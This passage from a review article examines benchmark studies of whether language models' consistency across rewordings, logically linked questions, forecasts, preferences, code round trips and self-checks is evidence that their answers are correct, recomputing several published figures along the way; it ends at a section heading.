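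Elazar and colleagues' baseline, which always gives the most common answer, is consistent for the same reason. A model can also be consistent by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts, Qwen2.5-7B had the steadiest results of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, and it declined to answer 97% of the questions.

Some of the positive correlation among larger models is automatic, since high accuracy forces a model's answers to agree. These models can still be sensitive to wording. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases than on the original text, although their ranking hardly changed.

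### Right on one wording, right on all

Faghih and colleagues asked for free-form answers instead, on TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and automatic filters discarded any paraphrase that was too similar to the original question or changed its meaning. The models always gave their most likely output, so random sampling could not cause any of the differences.

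Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the wordings. They also counted how often a model was right on at least one wording, and how often on every wording. These are the TruthfulQA results for Qwen3, in percent, without and then with reasoning:

| Parameters | Right on the original wording | Mismatch rate | Right on at least one wording | Right on every wording |
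|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20 / 21 | 22 / 20 | 43 / 35 | 9 / 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 17 / 53 | 23 / 18 | 37 / 65 | 7 / 34 |
| 4 billion | 36 / 68 | 19 / 11 | 63 / 75 | 17 / 48 |
| 8 billion | 47 / 73 | 16 / 8 | 68 / 80 | 32 / 62 |
| 14 billion | 63 / 76 | 12 / 10 | 74 / 79 | 41 / 65 |
| 32 billion | 65 / 82 | 14 / 10 | 76 / 88 | 44 / 70 |

Larger models gave more consistent answers, and so did models that used reasoning. But the results with and without reasoning cover somewhat different questions, because Faghih and colleagues kept only answers on which enough of their automatic judges agreed. For the largest model, that left 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

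On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 18% for the smallest model to 4% for the largest without reasoning, and from 13% to 3% with it. The exception was SimpleQA, where reasoning raised the largest model's mismatch rate from 15% to 21% and its accuracy stayed at about 4%. In a side experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, having models write out five solutions and vote also lowered consistency across paraphrases, by about 7%, and usually raised accuracy by less than 3%. Reasoning seems to improve consistency more when a model can work out the answer than when it must recall a fact.

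Average accuracy can hide most of this instability. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning scored 16.9% both with its label for the original wording and with its most common label across wordings. The two labels differed on 23% of questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not reliably retrieve it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a correct free-form answer. This argument is strong for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but weaker for TruthfulQA, where the right answer is often that nothing happens and each paraphrase gives the model another chance to say so.

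#### How many of the errors repeat?

On the two factual benchmarks, the study compares whether answers are labeled correct or incorrect, not the answers themselves. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording and Melbourne under another, it counts as stable because both answers are incorrect. The mismatch rate therefore does not show how many errors are consistent.

The labels still give some idea of whether stability is a sign of correctness. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning kept the same label across all wordings for 41% of the questions it first got right and 47% of the others, so a stable label was no evidence of correctness for the smallest model. The figures were 68% and 59% for Qwen3-32B, and 77% and 46% for GPT-4.1. These comparisons probably understate the value of agreement for all three models, because the second figure counts refusals and switches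 between different wrong answers as stable.

For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues also compared the models' numerical answers, which lets us estimate how often errors repeat. If a model answers two random wordings of the same GSM8K problem, with error rate e and probability m that exactly one answer is right, then both answers are wrong with probability e − m/2. If v is the probability that the two answers differ, then they are both wrong and different with probability v − m.

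| Without reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all wordings (e) | 42% | 11% |
| Exactly one of the two answers is right (m) | 23% | 9% |
| The two numbers differ (v) | 42% | 11% |
| Both are wrong (e − m/2) | 30% | 7% |
| Both are wrong, with the same number | 11% | 5% |
| Share of both-wrong pairs with the same number | 37% | 70% |

The larger model repeated a wrong number less often, on 5% of pairs instead of 11%. But when it was wrong under both wordings, it was about twice as likely to give the same wrong number. The 70% is imprecise because the published figures are rounded, and they are consistent with anything from about 55% to 85%. Both shares are also somewhat too high, since the measure sometimes pairs a wording with itself. The models in between fit the trend, with about 52% at 1.7 billion parameters, 64% at 4 billion and 73% at 8 billion.

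Some of the larger model's apparent errors may come from flawed paraphrases in the test. Human annotators agreed with the paraphrase filter on 92% of GSM8K pairs, so a few paraphrases probably changed the problem. When Faghih and colleagues required a second, stronger model to approve each paraphrase, Qwen3-32B's mismatch rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Flawed paraphrases therefore account for more of the measured instability in strong models than in weak ones.

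### Adding a sentence instead of rewording

To avoid changing the question's meaning, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, left the question as it was and put a neutral sentence in front of it. For example, they preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They sampled each model 30 times without such sentences and 30 times with them, then compared the two sets of answers. For answers that can be counted, the score is

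1 − ½ Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

where pₐ and qₐ are the shares of answer a without and with the added sentence. If "Sydney" drops from 60% to 30% and "Canberra" rises from 30% to 60%, the score is 1 − ½(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91. This measures how much the answers shift, and not how well they agree. A model that divides its answers evenly between two cities in both conditions would score 1, apart from sampling noise. A simpler version, which measures how often an answer from one set matches an answer from the other, did almost as well on SimpleQA.

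Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and ten more models on just one of those benchmarks, the high-school statistics questions from MMLU. They counted a model as correct on a question if at least half of its samples were right, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated those questions from the rest. The table gives the AUROC first averaged over the 16 models, then for the smallest and largest Llama models.

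| Benchmark | Type of answer | Sampling agreement | Paraphrase agreement | Added sentence | Added sentence, Llama 1B | Added sentence, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Number | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| FActScore | Biography | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| HumanEval | Computer code | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | Short fact | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
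| CommonsenseQA | One of five options | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MMLU statistics | One of four options | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The added sentence beat the other two methods on every benchmark, usually by a small margin. The type of answer mattered more than the method. All three methods did worst on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which fits Feng and colleagues' suggestion that errors there concentrate on a few options. On the statistics questions, stability was barely better than guessing for the average model. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions on which the models were usually wrong and rarely changed their answers when the sentence was added. They attribute this to shared misconceptions.

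They conclude from the Llama and Mistral families that the score becomes more informative as models grow. The Llama results support this on four of the six benchmarks. On HumanEval the AUROC was slightly lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and on SimpleQA it fell from 0.94 to 0.67. The 0.94 is not very reliable, because the smallest model got almost every SimpleQA question wrong, so the figure depends on a handful of correct answers.

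Wu and colleagues also plotted the scores of all 26 models by release date and found that newer models shifted less, which they describe as growing credibility. They show this trend only for the statistics questions, where stability was the weakest sign of correctness. The trend is good evidence that newer models are steadier on that benchmark, but weak evidence that their steady answers are right.

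### What correlations across models can show

A correlation across models, like the +0.79 reported by Lunardi and colleagues, does not show how accuracy and consistency are related within one model, where the correlation can even be negative. In the 2022 TruthfulQA study, GPT-3 was the most accurate and most consistent model, but within OPT-2.7B the correlation between accuracy and consistency was slightly negative.

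Such a correlation also doesn't show what share of the errors is consistent. In the GSM8K figures for Qwen3, the largest model is more accurate and more consistent than the smallest, and a larger share of its errors repeats. Each model's accuracy and overall consistency don't show that share, so measuring it requires comparing the wrong answers with each other, question by question.

The number of data points can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each model in the study by Lunardi and colleagues contributes six points, one per benchmark, and several models belong to the same family. The correlation does not isolate the effect of size, since larger models often differ in their training too, even within the Qwen3 series.

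Ranking models by consistency would be useful when no answer key exists, but a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy among known models is not enough to justify it. A model that always picks the first option would rank at the top, as would one that always declines to answer. Checking whether a model's answers vary from question to question would catch both, but it would miss a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question and repeats it under every wording.

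## Benchmark evidence: logically linked questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording will pass a paraphrase test. Questions about related facts can still expose the error, because the wrong answer may conflict with the model's other answers. The table gives an example of each of five common tests, with answers from an imaginary model that classifies whales as fish.

| Test | Linked questions | The model's answers |
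|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Is a whale a fish?" "Is it false that a whale is a fish?" | Yes; No |
| Contrapositive | "If an animal is a whale, must it be a fish?" "If an animal is not a fish, must it be something other than a whale?" | Yes; Yes |
| Implication | "Is a whale a fish?" "Is a whale an animal?" | Yes; Yes |
| Transitivity | "Are all whales fish?" "Do all fish have gills?" "Do all whales have gills?" | Yes; Yes; Yes |
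| Probabilities that must add up | "How likely is it that a whale is a fish?" "How likely is it that a whale is not a fish?" | 95%; 5% |

The model passes all five tests, although every row contains a false answer. Twenty unrelated true-or-false questions have 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of answers that would pass, and only one is entirely correct. Adding questions that link the facts rules out some of these sets, but any set whose answers could all be true together would still pass.

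These tests detect a false belief only when it conflicts with another of the model's beliefs. For example, a model that answers that whales are fish and that fish have gills fails the transitivity test if it also answers that whales have no gills. The more correct answers the model gives about whales, the more chances there are for a conflict.

A model can score low on linked questions because it lacks some of the answers, not because its beliefs conflict. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A model that replies "I don't know" to the second question has not contradicted its answer to the first.

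### Rewriting a logic question

Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining and the fact that it is raining. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another version uses the question "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

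| Model | Right on the base question | Right on all five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column family consistency, but it requires correct answers, so a model that got all five versions wrong in compatible ways would fail. We can still work out a minimum rate of contradiction. GPT-5.4-mini failed 39.7% of the families and missed the base question in only 1.1%, so in at least 38.6% it answered the base question correctly and contradicted that answer in another version.

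The gap is too large to be explained by the model having to answer five versions correctly instead of one. If every version had been as easy as the base question and errors had been independent, the model would have got every version right in about 95% of families. Its errors were concentrated in the logical rewrites. It answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in 72% of cases, compared with 99% for the base question and the passive-voice version. The difference between the two model sizes would also not have been visible from the base questions alone.

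Reasoning helped the smaller model a great deal. It seemed to have no overall effect on the larger one, GPT-5.4, though that model failed different questions with reasoning than without it. The table shows how many families GPT-5.4 failed in each category, out of 50.

| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
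| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws and multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

With reasoning, 40 of GPT-5.4's 47 failures were quantifier families. Excluding that category, the model was right on every version in 97.7% of families with reasoning and 85.7% without it. On the 250 quantifier questions, the model with reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, all of which were wrong according to the answer key. Some of these answers may reflect a stricter convention than the one used in the key. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not imply that some unicorns do, because there may be no unicorns.

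These errors are partly consistent. The 119 answers fell in 40 families, an average of about three of the five versions in each. If the model had answered "Cannot be determined" to all five, it would have been perfectly self-consistent, since negating the question doesn't change that answer.

### Consistency that falls with size

Richardson and colleagues found the opposite trend in base models, where larger models broke some rules more often. Their tests compare the probabilities of possible next words. One sentence begins "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", using the scientific name for the cat flea. If "flea" is an acceptable next word, "insect" must be too.

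A word can be acceptable and still have a low probability, because it shares the total with every other acceptable word. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by an estimate of how many words could plausibly come next, and treat the result as the probability that the word is acceptable. If this gives a for the specific word and b for the broader one, and the two are independent, the rule holds with probability

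1 − a(1 − b)

Random assignments would satisfy the rule 75% of the time, so an example counts as consistent if its result is above 0.75. The results for the flea example from the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models are as follows.

| | 270 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "flea" is acceptable (a) | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| "insect" is acceptable (b) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| The rule holds | 0.98 | 0.19 |
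| Verdict | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The small model passes because it doesn't classify the species as a flea, and an implication with a false premise is automatically true. The large model fails because it favours the more precise word. There is no evidence here that it classifies fleas as something other than insects.

Richardson and colleagues also ran a version in which the facts had to be true, so a model could not pass by rejecting the premise. The table gives the share of consistent examples for the smallest and then the largest model in each family.

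| Family | Implication | Transitivity | Implication, facts required | Transitivity, facts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 12 billion | 80% → 45% | 81% → 40% | 40% → 41% | 41% → 45% |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | 69% → 50% | 53% → 35% | 61% → 44% | 65% → 51% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | 83% → 64% | 76% → 56% | 52% → 53% | 59% → 60% |

The fall disappears for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, so in those families it mostly reflects a stage at which small models lack the relevant knowledge. It remains for Llama 3. On the implication test, Llama's average score for broader words fell from 0.66 to 0.50 while its score for specific words hardly changed, so a shift from "insect" to "flea" cannot fully explain the fall. Its larger models might spread probability over other valid words, or they might know less about the broader categories. Asking directly whether a cat flea is an insect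 would help separate these possibilities. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

### Models that favour yes or no

Yes-or-no questions remove the competition between valid words, but a model can answer "Yes" to everything. Negating a question, unlike rewording it, exposes such a model.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "probably" implies "might", but not vice versa. They turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, wherever a model allowed it. Qwen3-0.6B scored 55% overall, but it was right on 94% of the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and 10% of those whose correct answer was "No". Hasan and colleagues report the lower of these two accuracies as a "competence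 floor". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

The strongest models have low floors partly because of how the benchmark scores negated questions. For example, given that Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The benchmark's answer is "Yes", because "might" does not imply "probably". But the premise doesn't settle whether he will probably be there, so "No" is at least as reasonable. When Gemma 4 31B instead had to judge whether the inference was valid or invalid, it answered almost every question correctly.

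Using only the affirmative questions avoids this problem. The floor rises to 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.57 to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, but drops to 0.03 for Qwen3-0.6B. Still, only ten models exceed 0.5. The weaker models' bias is therefore real, but the original floor understates what the best models can do.

The next table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. Bias is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy on "Yes" questions and its accuracy on "No" questions.

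| Family | Bias | Floor on affirmative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion | 0.84 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.81 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 4, E2B to 31B | 0.66 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 to 32 billion | 0.39 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.35 |

Bias fell with size in three of the four families, though not steadily. Gemma 3's bias jumped to 0.75 at 1 billion parameters before falling again. Bias rose in the fourth family, DeepSeek-R1, but that rise is hard to interpret because the smallest model gave no clear answer to 62% of the questions. In all four families, the largest model had a higher floor on affirmative questions than the smallest. Here, larger models became better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones, not just more consistent.

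### When the truth is unknown or comes late

Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to chess positions, bail decisions and forecasts. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the rating, but the rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations cut inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a defendant but granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

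GPT-4's forecasts were more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the size of the improvement depended on the rule. The share of question pairs that strongly violated the negation rule fell from 53% to 11%. Strong violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, fell only from 69% to 59%. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite lowered negation violations further, to 3%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 13% to 17%.

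#### Does consistency predict forecasting accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten checks with actual forecasting results. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a statement with probability p whose negation has probability q, the guaranteed profit is

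−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This value is zero when p + q = 1. The threshold for failing a check is about 0.01, the value when p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

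| Check | Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check predicted forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check's correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets. The models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so the combined checks were only slightly better than a general exam at predicting forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Like the correlations across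 models on reworded questions, these correlations don't show how consistency and accuracy are related within one forecaster.

A forecaster can also satisfy several checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation tests, for example.

#### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting consistency violations improves the Brier score. They adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts until the trader could no longer profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

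In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test with GPT-5.1 and a news search tool. For each question, they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. They then compared several ways of revising the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
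|---|---|---|
| Project the forecasts onto a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. Averaging left about half of the violations and improved accuracy more than either. The trained model improved accuracy the most, but its training rewarded accurate forecasts as well as consistent ones. When the model had no access to the reasoning behind each forecast, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on evidence in that reasoning that the probabilities did not contain.

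Training for accuracy may improve consistency more reliably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews work on coherence, describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training did not target consistency.

Violations are more common in some setups than in others. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two consistency checks that compared possible outcomes of a single event.

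### Preferences, where no answer is correct

Coherence among preferences cannot be a sign of correctness, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. It is also weak evidence of what a model prefers, since a model that always chose the outcome with more suffering could be perfectly coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that coherence was high and rose with model size. Their tests included transitivity, which requires that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new sets of outcomes and replicated the link between capability and coherence.

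In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a single ranking to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took outcomes from that study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. In one ladder, shown in slides from their lab, MINT, the lowest step is a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each comparison 20 times. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over the same alternative at least as often. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers the improved version to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the improved version.

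The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, but the middle-sized model was the most coherent both with and without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent than the models they learn from, though they say this needs more research.

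Under this measure, a drop from 50% to 45%, a single choice out of 20, is enough to fail a comparison, so a low score can come from many small reversals as well as from large ones. The measure can also give a perfect score to a model that ignores what the options say. Half the trials present the options in reverse order, so a model that always picked the first option would choose every step exactly half the time. Ajayi and colleagues separately compare the steps of each ladder with each other, which would detect such a model.

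Both sets of findings can be right. A larger model's choices might fit a single ranking of the original outcomes more closely and still reverse when someone edits those outcomes. Some reversals may have little to do with values. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models often weighted identical investment portfolios differently when the portfolios' labels or positions changed.

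## Benchmark evidence: round trips, answer formats and languages

To test a model with linked questions, researchers need to know how the questions are linked. One option is a round trip, in which the model converts material into another form and then converts its own output back. This works with any material the model can convert both ways. Researchers can also ask the same question in a different answer format or language. Passing any of these tests is evidence of truth only if wrong answers fail more often than right ones.

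### Round trips through code

In the round trip used by Allamanis and colleagues, a model describes a few lines of a working program in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace those lines with the description, the model writes new code from it, and the program's tests check the result. They do this with three descriptions of the same lines, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. The length limit makes it harder to pass by copying the code into the description.

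A false description can also pass if the model makes the same mistake when describing the code and when rebuilding it. For example, a model that confuses the median with the mean might describe code that averages a list as "return the median", then read that description and write code that averages a list, which would pass every test. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) recommends independent checks for this reason. Another safeguard is to have a second model rebuild the code, as *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) does. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both steps because a model that programs well could otherwise get a low score for following another model's poor descriptions.

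Their scores closely tracked ordinary programming ability. Across seven models, the correlation with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt, was 0.96 on each of two benchmarks. Three models with the same number of parameters ranked in the same order on both measures, so size alone doesn't explain the correlation. But the test starts from code known to work and uses it as an answer key, so it measures whether a model can recover a correct program, not whether a program the model wrote itself is correct.

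#### When the model writes the first program

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from a written specification instead. The model writes a program, describes it, writes a second program from that description, and continues for up to five round trips. The model counts as consistent if every program in the chain gives the same outputs on the test inputs. If the first program is wrong, the chain is still consistent as long as the later programs give the same wrong outputs.

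Min and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are different properties. For example, StarChat-Beta was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama-Instruct on both of their benchmarks but less consistent on both. Even with such exceptions, their results for 13 models give a strong correlation between accuracy and five-step consistency, 0.92 on one benchmark and 0.93 on the other.

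Their published scores also let us make a more useful comparison, between how often correct and incorrect first programs stay consistent through five round trips. We can calculate both rates from the share of problems with a correct first program, the share with a consistent chain, and the share with both. The table shows the results for the 163 problems of HumanEvalPlus.

| Model | First program right | Right programs that survive | Wrong programs that survive | Survivors that are right |
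|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 11% | 33% | 7% | 38% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 18% | 28% | 7% | 44% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 25% | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 27% | 30% | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 56% | 35% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 49% | 84% |

For every model, wrong programs pass the round trip less often than right ones, so a pass is some evidence of correctness. A program that passes is much more likely to be right if it comes from GPT-4 than from the smallest StarCoderBase. But about half of GPT-4's wrong programs also pass, compared with 7% of the small model's. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much we learn from a pass, is 4.8 for the small model and 1.7 for GPT-4.

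We would expect this as models get better at translating between code and English. A perfect translator would preserve what every program does, including its bugs, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. The round trip would then provide no evidence about whether the first program was right.

The numbers are small, since GPT-4 got only 41 programs wrong, and the GPT models differ from StarCoderBase in training as well as size. Among the StarCoderBase models, the number of surviving wrong programs rose only from 10 to 15. The second benchmark, MBPP, shows the same pattern, with 28% of wrong programs surviving for the smallest StarCoderBase and 73% for GPT-4. But MBPP has only about three test inputs per problem, so programs that behave differently can more easily appear to match.

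Recent models still fail some round trips. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) has models work out a program's output and then reconstruct the input from it, and finds that neither fine-tuning nor self-reflection makes them fully consistent. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models turned a percentage into a word and the word back into a percentage. Four of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, had an average error no lower than the 25 points they would get by always answering 50%. A model could also do very well on this test while misusing the words, for example by using "unlikely" for 80% and then reading it back as 80%.

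### Models that check their own answers

In June 2023, Li and colleagues had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. On average, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79% and the smaller Alpaca-30B 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia questions but 62% on a task where it had to change one number in an equation to reach a new total.

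Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of answers and judgements, without labels showing which were correct. They did this for three rounds, each time collecting new pairs from the latest version of the model. Average consistency rose from 65% to 94%. (The starting figure is higher than 60% because they let the model reason step by step on the arithmetic tasks.) The effect on answer quality varied.

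| Task | Consistency before, after one round, after three | Score of generated answers before, after one round, after three |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 80%, 93%, 96% | 66%, 67%, 68% |
| Changing one number in an equation | 71%, 82%, 97% | 44%, 63%, 48% |
| Writing in line with an assigned persona | 49%, 87%, 98% | 42%, 78%, 84% |

Consistency and quality rose together on the persona task. On the equation task, the last two rounds made the model more consistent but undid most of its gain in accuracy.

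The trivia results give a rough minimum for how many wrong answers passed the model's own check. Before training, 33.7% of the answers were wrong, but the answer and the check were inconsistent on only 20.1% of questions. Even if every inconsistency involved a wrong answer, at least 13.6% of the questions had wrong answers that passed the check, which is 40% of the errors. After training, 32.5% of the answers were wrong and only 3.6% of pairs were inconsistent, so at least 89% of the errors passed. Some of these errors may be right answers in an unexpected form, because the scoring required an exact match.

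Agreement was still weak evidence of correctness on these questions. Li and colleagues report exact-match scores 10% higher among consistent pairs than among inconsistent ones.

#### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare how models define a concept with how they use it. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

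They also had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. Their score is twice the rate of disagreement, so 1 corresponds to guessing. The table gives the actual rates, which are half their scores, alongside the share of written examples that outside graders marked as wrong.

| Model | Disagreed with its own example | Wrote a wrong example after a correct definition |
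|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest wrong examples and was among the models most likely to reject their own examples. DeepSeek-R1 almost never rejected its own, although graders marked 39% of them as wrong. The two columns come from different prompts, so we can't subtract one from the other, but DeepSeek-R1 rejected so few examples that it probably approved most of its wrong ones. Its approval is therefore very weak evidence that an example is right.

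The result also depends on the questions. In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answer the new questions and grade those answers. OpenAI's o3-mini disagreed with itself on about 2% of the examples in the first test and on 33% of the answers in this one. The study didn't compare sizes of one model, so it can't show how either rate changes with scale.

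#### Does checking improve with scale?

Self-checking would become more informative if models' ability to spot errors improved faster than their ability to avoid them. *UQ* (2025) found that, on very hard exam questions, accuracy at judging answers rose faster than accuracy at giving them as models became more capable. But each model judged answers written by other models. A model is less likely to notice an error if it shares the misconception behind it, so the benefit may be smaller when it judges its own work.

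For simple facts, the advantage of checking over answering may be temporary. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts and found that models could verify a fact better than they could produce it only within a certain range of exposure in training. Once a model has seen a fact often enough, it can do both. A model would presumably also learn to both produce and approve a falsehood that appears often in its training text.

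### Multiple choice, open answers and layout

A model can pick the right option without knowing the answer, for example by ruling out the others, and it can also be misled by a tempting wrong option. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, includes the same questions in both formats. Five commercial models gave these results:

| | Open answer clearly right | Open answer clearly wrong |
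|---|---|---|
| Right option | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option | 6% | 15% |

The remaining 39% of open answers were partly right. With those excluded, models that chose the right option also gave the right open answer 53% of the time, compared with 29% for models that chose a wrong one. Success in one format is related to success in the other but predicts it poorly. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, and four of them then chose a more dramatic option instead of it.

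A model should repeat wrong guesses less often than right answers when the format switches from multiple choice to open, because unrelated guesses rarely match in free text. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) confirms that chance agreement nearly disappears once the options are removed. The switch is a weaker test of misconceptions, since a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can choose it from a list and also write it unprompted. The audio results can't separate guesses from misconceptions, because the 15% that failed both formats includes repeated mistakes and unrelated ones.

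#### Colons, capitals and line breaks

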